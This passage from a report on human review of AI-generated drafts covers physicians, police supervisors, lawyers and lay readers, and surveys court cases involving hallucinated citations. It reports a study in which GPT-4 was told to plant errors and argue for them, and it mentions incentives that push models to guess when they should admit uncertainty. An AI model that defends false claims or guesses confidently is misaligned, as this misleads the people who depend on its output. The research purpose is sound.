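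Even a citation checker can miss a misdescribed source. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It linked to a real case that no court had overturned, and LexisNexis's own citation checker marked the case as sound, but the case relied on an earlier one that the Supreme Court had overruled. To catch the error, a lawyer would have had to read the cited case and know what had happened since. The problem is milder in news. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) that an assistant may cite a page that merely cites the original, so a reader who follows the link still has to find the original.

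An AI answer can repeat a claim from its source without saying who made it. Searching the source for the exact words may not reveal the error, because the reader also has to notice who said them. In a lawsuit over the online game *Second Life*, the judgment quotes an announcement by the defendant, Linden Research, that it would recognise players' "full intellectual property protection" for what they created. Westlaw's answer presented this as the court's own position. A lawyer who searched the judgment for the phrase would find it and might take the citation to be correct. Copilot made the same mistake when it repeated as fact a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview.

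Retrieval should reduce the number of invented cases, the error for which courts have punished lawyers, because the links come from a database. But a disproportionate share of the remaining errors are slow to check, and Magesh and colleagues consider them potentially more dangerous than outright inventions for this reason. When a law firm moves from a general chatbot to a specialised tool, *h* may therefore fall, but the detection rate *c* may fall too unless its lawyers start reading the cases instead of only looking them up.

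### Few questions and no users

Hagar and colleagues rightly present their rates as rough indications. Twelve flawed responses out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 45%, and even that range assumes the responses are independent, although they all answer the same five questions. The EBU study has many more responses, but they cover only 30 questions. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, so a different set of 30 questions could have produced a very different average. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions to test the vendors' claims, and do not offer their rates as an estimate for everyday legal work.

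The products also change faster than researchers can grade them. By the time the EBU and BBC published their report in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The measured error rates will probably go out of date sooner than the types of error, since judgments will still quote the losing side and news articles will still quote politicians.

None of these audits observed anyone using an answer. Magesh and colleagues counted a citation to an overruled case as a hallucination, but one lawyer might open the case and find it a useful place to start, while another might paste the citation into a filing unread. In a separate BBC survey, just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, but a survey cannot show how many of them open the links.

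## Experiments in which professionals review AI drafts

To measure the detection rate *c*, researchers have to give drafts with known errors to people who review such documents for a living, then count the errors that remain. Few teams have done this. In the best-known experiment, doctors checking replies to patients missed about two-thirds of the flawed drafts.

### Four flawed replies out of eighteen

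Primary care physicians in the United States receive almost 50 electronic messages a day from patients, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help draft the replies. In April 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested how well physicians check these drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each worked through 18 patient messages, all with AI drafts that they could edit before sending.

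Four of the drafts contained errors. Biro and Ratwani describe them in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* gives more detail. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill without prompt treatment.

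In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed 18 drafts, 4 of which contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Each error was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to the medical reference service epocrates, so no single hard case explains the result. About 15% of the replies that physicians sent (22% × 67%) still contained a planted error.

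For each flawed draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unchanged. At least four others, and perhaps as many as eight, edited the draft but left the error in. Edits are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has checked the whole text.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Only one physician had caught all four errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had missed at least one.

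Each error required a different kind of checking. A careful reader can spot a misspelled drug name, but the vaccination advice looks wrong only to someone who knows the current guidance. To catch the missed ketoacidosis, a physician had to make the diagnosis from the patient's message, and only five did. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, and suggest that difficulty with omissions may therefore be specific to AI judges rather than common to all reviewers. Four errors are too few to establish that. The physicians also had the patient's message in front of them, whereas a doctor reviewing a consultation note has to remember what the patient said.

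Testing more physicians would give a more precise detection rate for these four errors, but would reveal little about others. The experiment also had no group that wrote replies unaided, so it cannot show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. Such a group would also be needed to test Biro and Ratwani's plausible suggestion that a diagnosis supplied by AI makes other possibilities harder to consider. The patients were fictitious, and a physician who knew the child might have recognised the danger sooner. However, physicians may also read more carefully in a study than at the end of a working day.

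### An invented splint in Seoul

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), Song, Park and colleagues asked six emergency physicians to write discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, the physicians edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The researchers had built the software themselves, and it worked from the hospital's written records instead of a recording.

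The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. That is a detection rate of 83%, compared with Biro's one-third, but it comes from six people reading one false passage and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to more than 99%. The physicians had also recently written their own notes on the same case, which gave them an unusually good chance of noticing the error.

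Six of the drafts left out relevant information. Of the 36 notes that the physicians had written by themselves for those cases, 21 (58%) left out the same item. Song and colleagues infer that the items were not very important, but doctors may also tend to miss the same things as the software. A hospital that counted only the omissions in AI drafts would blame the software for gaps that its doctors often leave too. The researchers did not check whether the physicians restored the missing items when they edited the drafts, so the study gives no detection rate for omissions.

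Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes without knowing how each had been written. Their average scores for correctness were 4.45 out of 5 for the unedited drafts, 4.38 for the edited drafts and 4.20 for the physicians' own notes. But the raters saw each draft six times, once beside each physician's notes, and may have recognised it. When the researchers counted only the first viewing, the differences in correctness were no longer significant. Editing did not measurably improve correctness, perhaps because the drafts contained so few invented details to remove.

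The physicians typically took 32 seconds to finish a note with a draft and 69.5 seconds without one. The junior doctors in Biro's earlier simulation of ambient scribes took almost four and a half minutes per draft. Biro counted only the mistakes they reported, so a detection rate cannot be calculated from that study.

Human review has worked better on notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. One possible reason is that a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, whereas an invented detail, such as a splint, fits the rest of the note. Reviewers therefore don't always miss most errors, but this result is a poor guide to how well they will catch details invented by a language model.

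### Ninety-two police supervisors

In American police departments, a supervisor usually reads an officer's report before approving it. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer at the University of South Carolina, and colleagues recruited 92 such supervisors. All were sergeants or above, and they had been responsible for approving reports for an average of almost 22 years. They made 354 assessments of 80 reports from a randomised trial, without knowing which ones officers had written with AI. Twenty of the reports came from Axon's product Draft One, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-assisted police reports. Adams's team ran the experiment, although Davis Vanguard's headline, *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026), credits the ACLU.

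The supervisors could not tell which reports involved AI. Their AUC (area under the curve) was 0.5, the same as a coin flip, while a perfect judge would score 1. The AUC is the chance that a reviewer rates a randomly chosen AI-assisted report as more likely to involve AI than a randomly chosen conventional one, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers, it is the average of the share of AI-assisted reports correctly identified and the share of conventional reports correctly identified. A supervisor who answered "AI" for about 40% of each kind would therefore score (0.4 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

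Health professionals did a little better in an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, included in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. They correctly identified 73% of replies written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but only 50% of those written by doctors, which gives an AUC of about 0.62.

Neither result measures how often supervisors catch errors. A supervisor could recognise AI prose and still miss a false statement in it, or spot the false statement without considering who wrote it. Adams and colleagues make the same point. A supervisor's job is to judge whether a report is good enough.

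The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports no differently overall but significantly lower on accuracy. The estimated difference would move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile on accuracy. The statistical evidence is modest. If AI made no difference, an accuracy gap this large would occur about 4% of the time, but the researchers tested six qualities, and the chance of at least one such result in six independent tests is about 21%. They also point out that the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six qualities, which would happen only about 3% of the time if each difference were independent and equally likely to go either way. But ratings of the same report tend to rise and fall together, so the six lower scores are weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

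Perceived accuracy also differs from actual accuracy. The supervisors came from departments across the country and had no memory of the incidents, so a low rating means only that a report looked less accurate to an experienced reader. It does not show which sentences, if any, were false.

The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, yet they approved about 22% of the reports in both groups. Adams and colleagues expected gaps because the software works only from a transcript, and they regard these approvals as a failure of oversight. The ACLU, by contrast, argues that experienced managers are not fooled by the software's polish. The lower ratings give that view some support, but the equal approval rates count against it.

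The approval rates were identical, but they are imprecise estimates. If the assessments were spread evenly, only about 89 concerned AI-assisted reports, and the true approval rates could differ by around ten percentage points in either direction. The experiment therefore rules out a large difference but not a moderate one.

### Taking advice and checking a draft

Several randomised trials have tested how physicians respond to a language model's wrong diagnosis. Taking advice is a different task from checking a draft, although the results are often used as evidence about reviewing. A physician who asks for a diagnosis can form an opinion first and notice if the model disagrees. A draft may contain 40 claims, and the reviewer has to notice the false one without being told where to look. Any sentence the physician ignores in a draft also goes into the record, whereas ignored advice has no effect.

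*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

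The group with correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages include three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's first-choice diagnosis was right about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong.

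That is a large effect, but both groups had access to AI, so the trial shows only how much worse physicians do with wrong advice than with right advice, not how they would have done without any. Some of the gap may come from losing useful help and some from following wrong advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show that the training failed, since physicians without it might have done even worse.

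In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it ran in the background, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested but the doctor did not.

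When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Much of the apparent overreliance was therefore doctors making the same mistake as the software independently. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish whether the assistant misled anyone. The assistant improved performance overall, raising the share of consultations in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The cases were deliberately difficult, and one of the three researchers works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

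How a model presents its advice may also matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some had no AI support, while others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept the model's own mistakes rather than planting errors.

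Radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis gave the same one in 25% to 31% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When the wrong diagnosis came with step-by-step reasoning, they gave it in 30% of cases. When they saw a ranked list with a wrong diagnosis at the top, 63% to 80% gave that diagnosis. The top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and the correct one appeared further down the list in three of them.

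The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the AI was wrong in a different number of cases in each format (five for the single diagnosis, seven for the list and four for the step-by-step reasoning). The list may also have contained more tempting mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors, because accuracy in that group was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis, which doesn't support that explanation. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The accuracy advantage was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

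Experience seems to help professionals avoid relying too much on AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, the odds of automation bias were about 11 times lower among those at the higher of two levels of training. The size of that effect is very uncertain because the study had so few trainees.

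### Why the detection rates vary

| Task | Reviewers | How often the AI was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 20 physicians | 4 of 18 drafts | Corrected about a third of the flawed drafts |
| Discharge notes | 6 physicians | 1 invention in 50 drafts | 5 of 6 removed it |
| Police reports | 92 supervisors | Unknown | Approved about 22%, with or without AI |
| Diagnosis of written cases | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases in one group | About 62% correct despite wrong advice (estimate) |
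| Diagnosis from scans | 101 radiologists | 4 to 7 of 20 cases | Avoided 20% to 75% of the model's wrong diagnoses |
| Simulated consultations | 13 physicians | Difficult cases chosen on purpose | Avoided 44% of wrong suggestions, or 61% without seeing them |

Only the first two rows measure whether reviewers corrected errors in a draft. Averaging their results would be misleading, because one concerns four serious errors in short messages and the other a single invention in a note. The scribe company's preprint that Fox and colleagues cite in their audit gives some support to Biro's figure. If all the errors flagged by the preprint's automated reviewer were real, unaided clinicians noticed them in roughly a quarter of the affected notes.

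Most of these experiments also use higher error rates than a professional would expect from a tool in daily use. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, but only after ten correct ones had established the system's credibility, as Sánchez explains. Frequent errors make an experiment cheaper to run, because each participant encounters several. Because of the prevalence effect, they may also make detection look better than it is at work, where serious errors are rarer. But experiments may make detection look worse than it is if people take more care with real patients. An error rate of 4 in 18 is not absurdly high for AI drafts, given that strict reviewers found errors in nearly a third of scribes' notes. However, few of those errors were as dangerous as a missed ketoacidosis.

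As with automatic checkers, the detection rate for reviewers should be reported alongside the share of correct material they leave alone. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, takes this pair of rates from research on how people use automation, where "appropriate reliance" means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. The reports of Biro's experiment give only the detection rate, so they do not show whether the physician who caught all four errors also rewrote correct replies.

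### No comparable test of lawyers or journalists

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail but not how likely anyone is to catch the failures. New York's rules nevertheless depend on lawyers reviewing what they file. There appears to be no experiment in which lawyers check AI-drafted filings with known errors, or in which journalists check AI-drafted copy. Experts graded the answers in audits of legal and news tools, but they were looking for errors and had time to read the sources.

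The medical figures may not carry over to either profession. Lawyers who look up every citation could detect close to 100% of invented cases. But Williams points out that finding an authority missing from a draft requires repeating the research that the tool was supposed to do. A New York judge has called the neglect of binding appeal decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings.

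## Experiments on readers of mostly accurate text

The nurse or insurer who later reads a clinical note was not at the consultation, and newspaper readers rarely know more about a story than what is in the article, so they can only judge whether a statement looks right. In the best-known experiment on this, members of the public noticed outlandish errors about half the time and subtle ones about a quarter of the time.

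### A pale violet sun

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, had ChatGPT write three answers to each of 54 general questions: one genuine, one with a minor error and one with a major error. For the question of what colour the Sun is when viewed from space, the genuine answer was white. The answer with a minor error was pale violet, with the explanation that there is no atmosphere. The answer with a major error was neon green, described as a closely guarded secret of space agencies.

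The researchers paid 419 people in the United States to rate 18 answers each, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| Version | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, with warning | Detected, no warning | Detected, with warning |
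|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Minor error | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Major error | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of genuine ones unchanged, so it did not simply make people suspicious of everything. But the effect was small, and people who had seen the warning still missed more than two-thirds of the minor errors. It also did not stop them from liking or sharing false answers. Across both groups, people liked 71% of the genuine answers and shared 15%. For answers with minor errors, the figures were 52% and 12%.

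Nahar and colleagues asked participants how they had recognised false answers. About 71% mentioned claims they could not verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. The study did not test why minor errors are more believable. The neon green sun gives a reader all three reasons for doubt, while the violet one gives hardly any, because the explanation about the atmosphere sounds just as sensible with the wrong colour to someone who doesn't already know that the Sun looks white from space.

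The two kinds of false answer also differ in tone. Some readers may have rejected the neon green sun because of the talk of secrets, without knowing anything about the sun's colour. So the 48% figure may overstate how often people notice a large error in sober prose, such as an invented chest examination in a clinical note.

A later experiment suggests that people miss errors partly because they have nothing to compare the answer with. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 560 people answers from three newer models. Participants again rated genuine answers highest and those with major errors lowest. Those who saw web search results beside the answers, or searched for themselves, rated both kinds of false answer lower than those who had only the text.

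Accurate material around an error can also make the error harder to find. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged AI answers to questions about research papers. Some wrong answers contained tangential background that obscured the central mistake and made it harder to check. Half of the experts worried that plausible errors would mislead people outside the field.

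The percentages from the 2024 experiment are a limited guide to real records for two reasons. Two-thirds of the answers were false, a far higher proportion than in a clinical note. Because of the prevalence effect, people might miss even more errors when errors are rare. But ordinary statements may be easier to judge than the answers in the experiment. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so some true answers would have looked wrong and some false ones familiar.

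### A false reason for choosing a medicine

Believing an error does harm only once it affects a decision. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered studies, with 295 and 242 participants. Participants read standard information about medicines, received an AI reply containing milder or more severe hallucinations, and chose a medicine.

In the first study, stronger hallucinations changed how participants understood a relationship involving risk. They also changed how participants weighed how soon a medicine starts to work against how long it lasts. Participants became more likely to confuse what the AI had told them with what they had read in the original information. The confusion was greatest for a made-up explanation of why one thing leads to another.

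An invented mechanism might be harder to keep apart from the evidence than a wrong number. Suppose an information sheet says that tablet A works faster than tablet B and causes more nausea, and the AI adds that A causes nausea *because* it works so fast. Both facts are on the sheet, but the AI invented the link. A patient explaining why she chose B will probably mention the link, since it turns two separate facts into a reason, and a week later she may well think she read it on the sheet.

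Participants in the second study talked through their decisions. After stronger hallucinations, they used more of the false material in their reasoning, criticised it less and relied less on the original evidence. They were also worse at identifying where the information had come from when they later recalled the exchange. Stronger hallucinations had a more limited effect on what they passed on to others. The main danger in these studies therefore arose when people made decisions, which for a clinical note is when the next doctor reads it and chooses a treatment.

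Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, paid experiment participants for accurate beliefs and found that false stories had a substantial effect on those beliefs, while false numbers had little or no effect. The effect of the stories disappeared when the researchers made them more neutral, which suggests that it came from their favourable or unfavourable tone. A dry account of how a drug works may not have such a tone, so a false one may not affect beliefs in the same way.

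Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) suggest that readers who can't recall the exact website a statement came from may still remember whether a chatbot or a person wrote it, provided the difference was obvious when they read it. A signed record usually removes that clue, because the invented sentence and the accurate ones appear under the same doctor's name.

### Copying before reading

These experiments used short answers or a single decision. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people at two universities and gave them longer tasks that are closer to drafting a document. Participants used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to include specific errors and defend them if challenged.

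| Task (15 minutes) | Errors in the model's help | What participants could check against |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the Moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with convincing reasons | Their own knowledge |
| Summarise a 700-word science article | 11 altered details, such as sneezing to flush out "cells" instead of "particulates" | The article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | A web search |

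For the summary and trip tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final work. For the ranking task, it was based on how much worse the participant did with the model than without it. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keypress and paste. Software cut these recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar stretches. The researchers then looked for groups that came mostly from high scorers or mostly from low scorers.

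In the trip task, people with high overreliance scores copied and pasted from the model five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs, and changed little. People with low scores pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text. In the summary and trip tasks, some participants scrolled steadily through the task page before turning to the model, but this never happened in the groups with high overreliance. In the ranking task, people with high scores kept going back to the model's list, while those with low scores read it and then ranked the items themselves.

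Some people with high scores had doubts. Nine participants paused during the ranking task and then typed questions to the model, and one of them pointed out that there is no air on the Moon. But the model was the source of the error and had been instructed to defend it. One participant disagreed with the ranking, discussed the reasons with the model and reported that "it convinced me".

The study shows only that reading the source first goes together with fewer errors, not that it prevents them. People who cared more about the task may have both read more and corrected more. The researchers also told participants to use the model, and set the time limit so that they would need it. Under those conditions, pasting whole paragraphs may have been a sensible way to finish. Testing whether the order matters would require randomly assigning some people to read the article before seeing the summary.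 That experiment would be worth doing, because a lawyer or doctor could easily adopt the habit of reading the source first.

### What people do after finding an error

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, using many open questions about their experience with ChatGPT. Among the 187 who used such tools, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. The 49% may include people who had never noticed an error, since only 68% reported having come across one.

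Some participants had not known about hallucinations and lost trust when they saw an example during the survey. One, who had used ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts, was alarmed. Others adjusted their trust to the stakes. One participant trusted the answers completely when a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" when they had to be correct.

Of the participants, 38% said they always verified what ChatGPT told them, 51% said they did so in some situations and 11% said they never did. These answers probably overstate how much people check, because some participants who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically. This matters a great deal for records, since an ambient scribe's note is a summary of a consultation. People may feel safe accepting a summary because they supplied the source themselves, but the model can still misstate it.

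*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether people notice errors when they use AI for a task. It focuses mainly on tools that an organisation offers under its own name, such as a company's service chatbot or a medical assistant. It distinguishes reliance on an answer from skepticism (recognising that the answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). All 18 studies in its table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism.

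This gap makes it hard to choose a remedy, because a person who acts on a false answer may never have doubted it, may have doubted it without checking, or may have checked it badly. The participant who argued with the model about the Moon already doubted it, so an independent source would have been more useful than a warning.

### Doubting the right things

Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for doubt. A reader may notice something odd in the answer, such as a contradiction, or may know that a certain kind of content is often wrong or especially important. The second reason is more useful against a well-written error because it applies even when nothing looks odd. Someone reading an AI-drafted clinical note could check every allergy, medicine and examination finding against another source and read the rest normally, because Fox and colleagues' audit found many errors in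 those items.

The evidence for this approach is promising but thin. In one experiment in the review, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI system tended to fail. However, none of the studies compared how carefully people read different kinds of content, so it is unclear whether readers check, say, a drug dose more carefully than a patient's occupation without being told to.

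Making people distrust AI in general may not stop them from believing its plausible but false claims. The review describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which an attempt to discredit AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. General warnings have also had mixed results, though the one in the 2024 experiment helped a little.

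Distrust can also do harm when the text is correct. Underreliance means failing to use output that is right, for example when a patient ignores an accurate warning about two medicines because software wrote it. In the 2024 experiment, participants recognised only 72% of the genuine answers as accurate. If people read a draft with 38 true claims and two minor errors in the same way, they would fail to accept about ten of the true claims and catch roughly one error for every two drafts. If they became more suspicious overall, they would catch more errors but also reject many more true claims, because the draft contains far more true claims than errors.

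Helping readers check answers can avoid this trade-off. In the 2025 experiment, participants who ran their own searches rated false answers lower and genuine answers higher. Search results that the researchers chose lowered belief in false answers but did not raise belief in genuine ones.

Readers also tend to be dissatisfied when software admits that it does not know something. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues showed 599 people genuine and false answers written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most participants also saw the system decline two or four of the 18 questions. They rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than genuine ones on a five-point scale, similar to the gap for minor errors in 2024. Yet they were far more satisfied with a false answer (about 3 out of 5) than with an unexplained refusal (about 1.2). A short explanation raised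 satisfaction to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were more frequent.

Participants also did not rate a system's answers as more accurate when it declined to answer some questions. Nahar and colleagues warn that developers who train models on such preferences may teach them to guess. Kalai and colleagues found that benchmarks create the same incentive.

### From paid volunteers to patients and jurors

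Professionals might do better than people who earn a few dollars for rating trivia, because they have more reason to try hard. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether paying for right answers makes a difference. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and made sure the AI advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

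In the fourth experiment, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, while those who could ask AI for advice declined 2%. Other participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. They declined 41% without AI and 8% with it. The payments also led people to ask for advice less often and raised the share of right answers among those with AI from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% that paid participants got right without AI.

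Incentives therefore reduce overreliance but do not remove it. A ten-cent incentive is a weak substitute for the risk of losing a medical licence, and advice that is almost always wrong is unlike a normal draft. But the physicians in Biro's simulation still missed two-thirds of the flawed replies, close to the share of minor errors that the public missed in 2024. The tasks differ too much to compare these figures directly, but the results give no reason to assume that professionals would do far better than the volunteers.

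The results probably carry over best to news audiences, who also read about general topics without the source in front of them. Even so, people may be less alert in everyday reading than they were in the experiments. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate accuracy after every answer, which reminded them to think about it. News readers usually get no such reminder. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom question whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. A byline or a doctor's signature may make them even less likely to question it, because it implies that someone has already checked.

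Patients have an advantage over the volunteers because they were at the consultation. The teacher in the telephone example would know that nobody had listened to her chest, and could say so if she read her note. She would be less able to judge whether ramipril was the likely cause of her cough, and access to a good model might not help. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, described in the same review, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual sources. The participants were seeking advice instead of reading a record, but the trial shows how much accurate information can be lost between a model and its user.

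Jurors are in a different position because lawyers on both sides can challenge the evidence. Jurors also often hear an officer testify instead of reading the police report, but the testimony helps only if the officer's memory is independent of the AI draft. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes simulated witness interviews about a robbery in which the robbers arrived on foot. In one exchange, a chatbot confirmed a participant's mistaken belief that the robbers had come by car and explained why the detail mattered. Participants who spoke to the chatbot formed more false memories.

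A draft is less persuasive than a conversation, so the effect on an officer may be weaker. But if the draft does change what the officer remembers, the officer could sincerely repeat the language model's error in court, and the jury would hear it as an eyewitness account.

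## Case records: court filings and published news

No experiment has tested how often lawyers or journalists catch errors in AI drafts, but court orders and published corrections record some of the errors they filed or printed. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers for a client suing an airline filed a brief in 2023 citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They stood by the cases and submitted fake copies of the opinions, also from ChatGPT, and Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*.

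### A database of 2,334 decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started this database in April 2025 because he could find little data on whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), he had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026.

Charlotin includes a decision only if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, so false citations that no judge wrote about are left out. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

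An entry doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was punished. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American entries in October 2026. In 885 of them, the party had no lawyer. Another 587 involved lawyers, and the database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of those (20%). When courts ordered lawyers to pay, the median amount was $3,000. Few entries name the AI tool. Of the 117 lawyer entries that do, about half mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 mention products sold to lawyers.

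The database has grown about twentyfold since May 2025, when Willison (2025) reported 116 cases. But in 2026 the quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, and the fourth quarter had 117 cases so far when Robert wrote in November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall probably comes from delays in finding decisions. The database gained 150 entries between 10 October and late November. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, at most 117 of these entries were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older decisions added late. Earlier in the year, Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* gave Charlotin's figure of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. The first-quarter figure has since reached 462, and the figures for later quarters may rise too.

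Other collections use different rules for what to include. Matthew Lee, a barrister, had listed 100 British entries by October 2026. Of these, 64% involved people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that the list includes suspected and disputed errors and does not show which group makes more mistakes.

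Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by problems with AI. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that AI had invented. The count also includes problems other than invented rulings. In one case, a police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a tear-jerking victim statement that would secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned this way of preparing a statement, whether or not the statement contained an error, and left the offender's four-year sentence in place.

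### Four invented witnesses

Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in New Mexico, took on the appeal of Oscar Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence for murdering the mother of his children. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

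The resulting brief described testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, including two police officers. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), drawing on the court's order, reports that the brief also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. Some of the inventions could even have hurt Sandoval, since the brief claimed that one man had testified that Sandoval threatened him.

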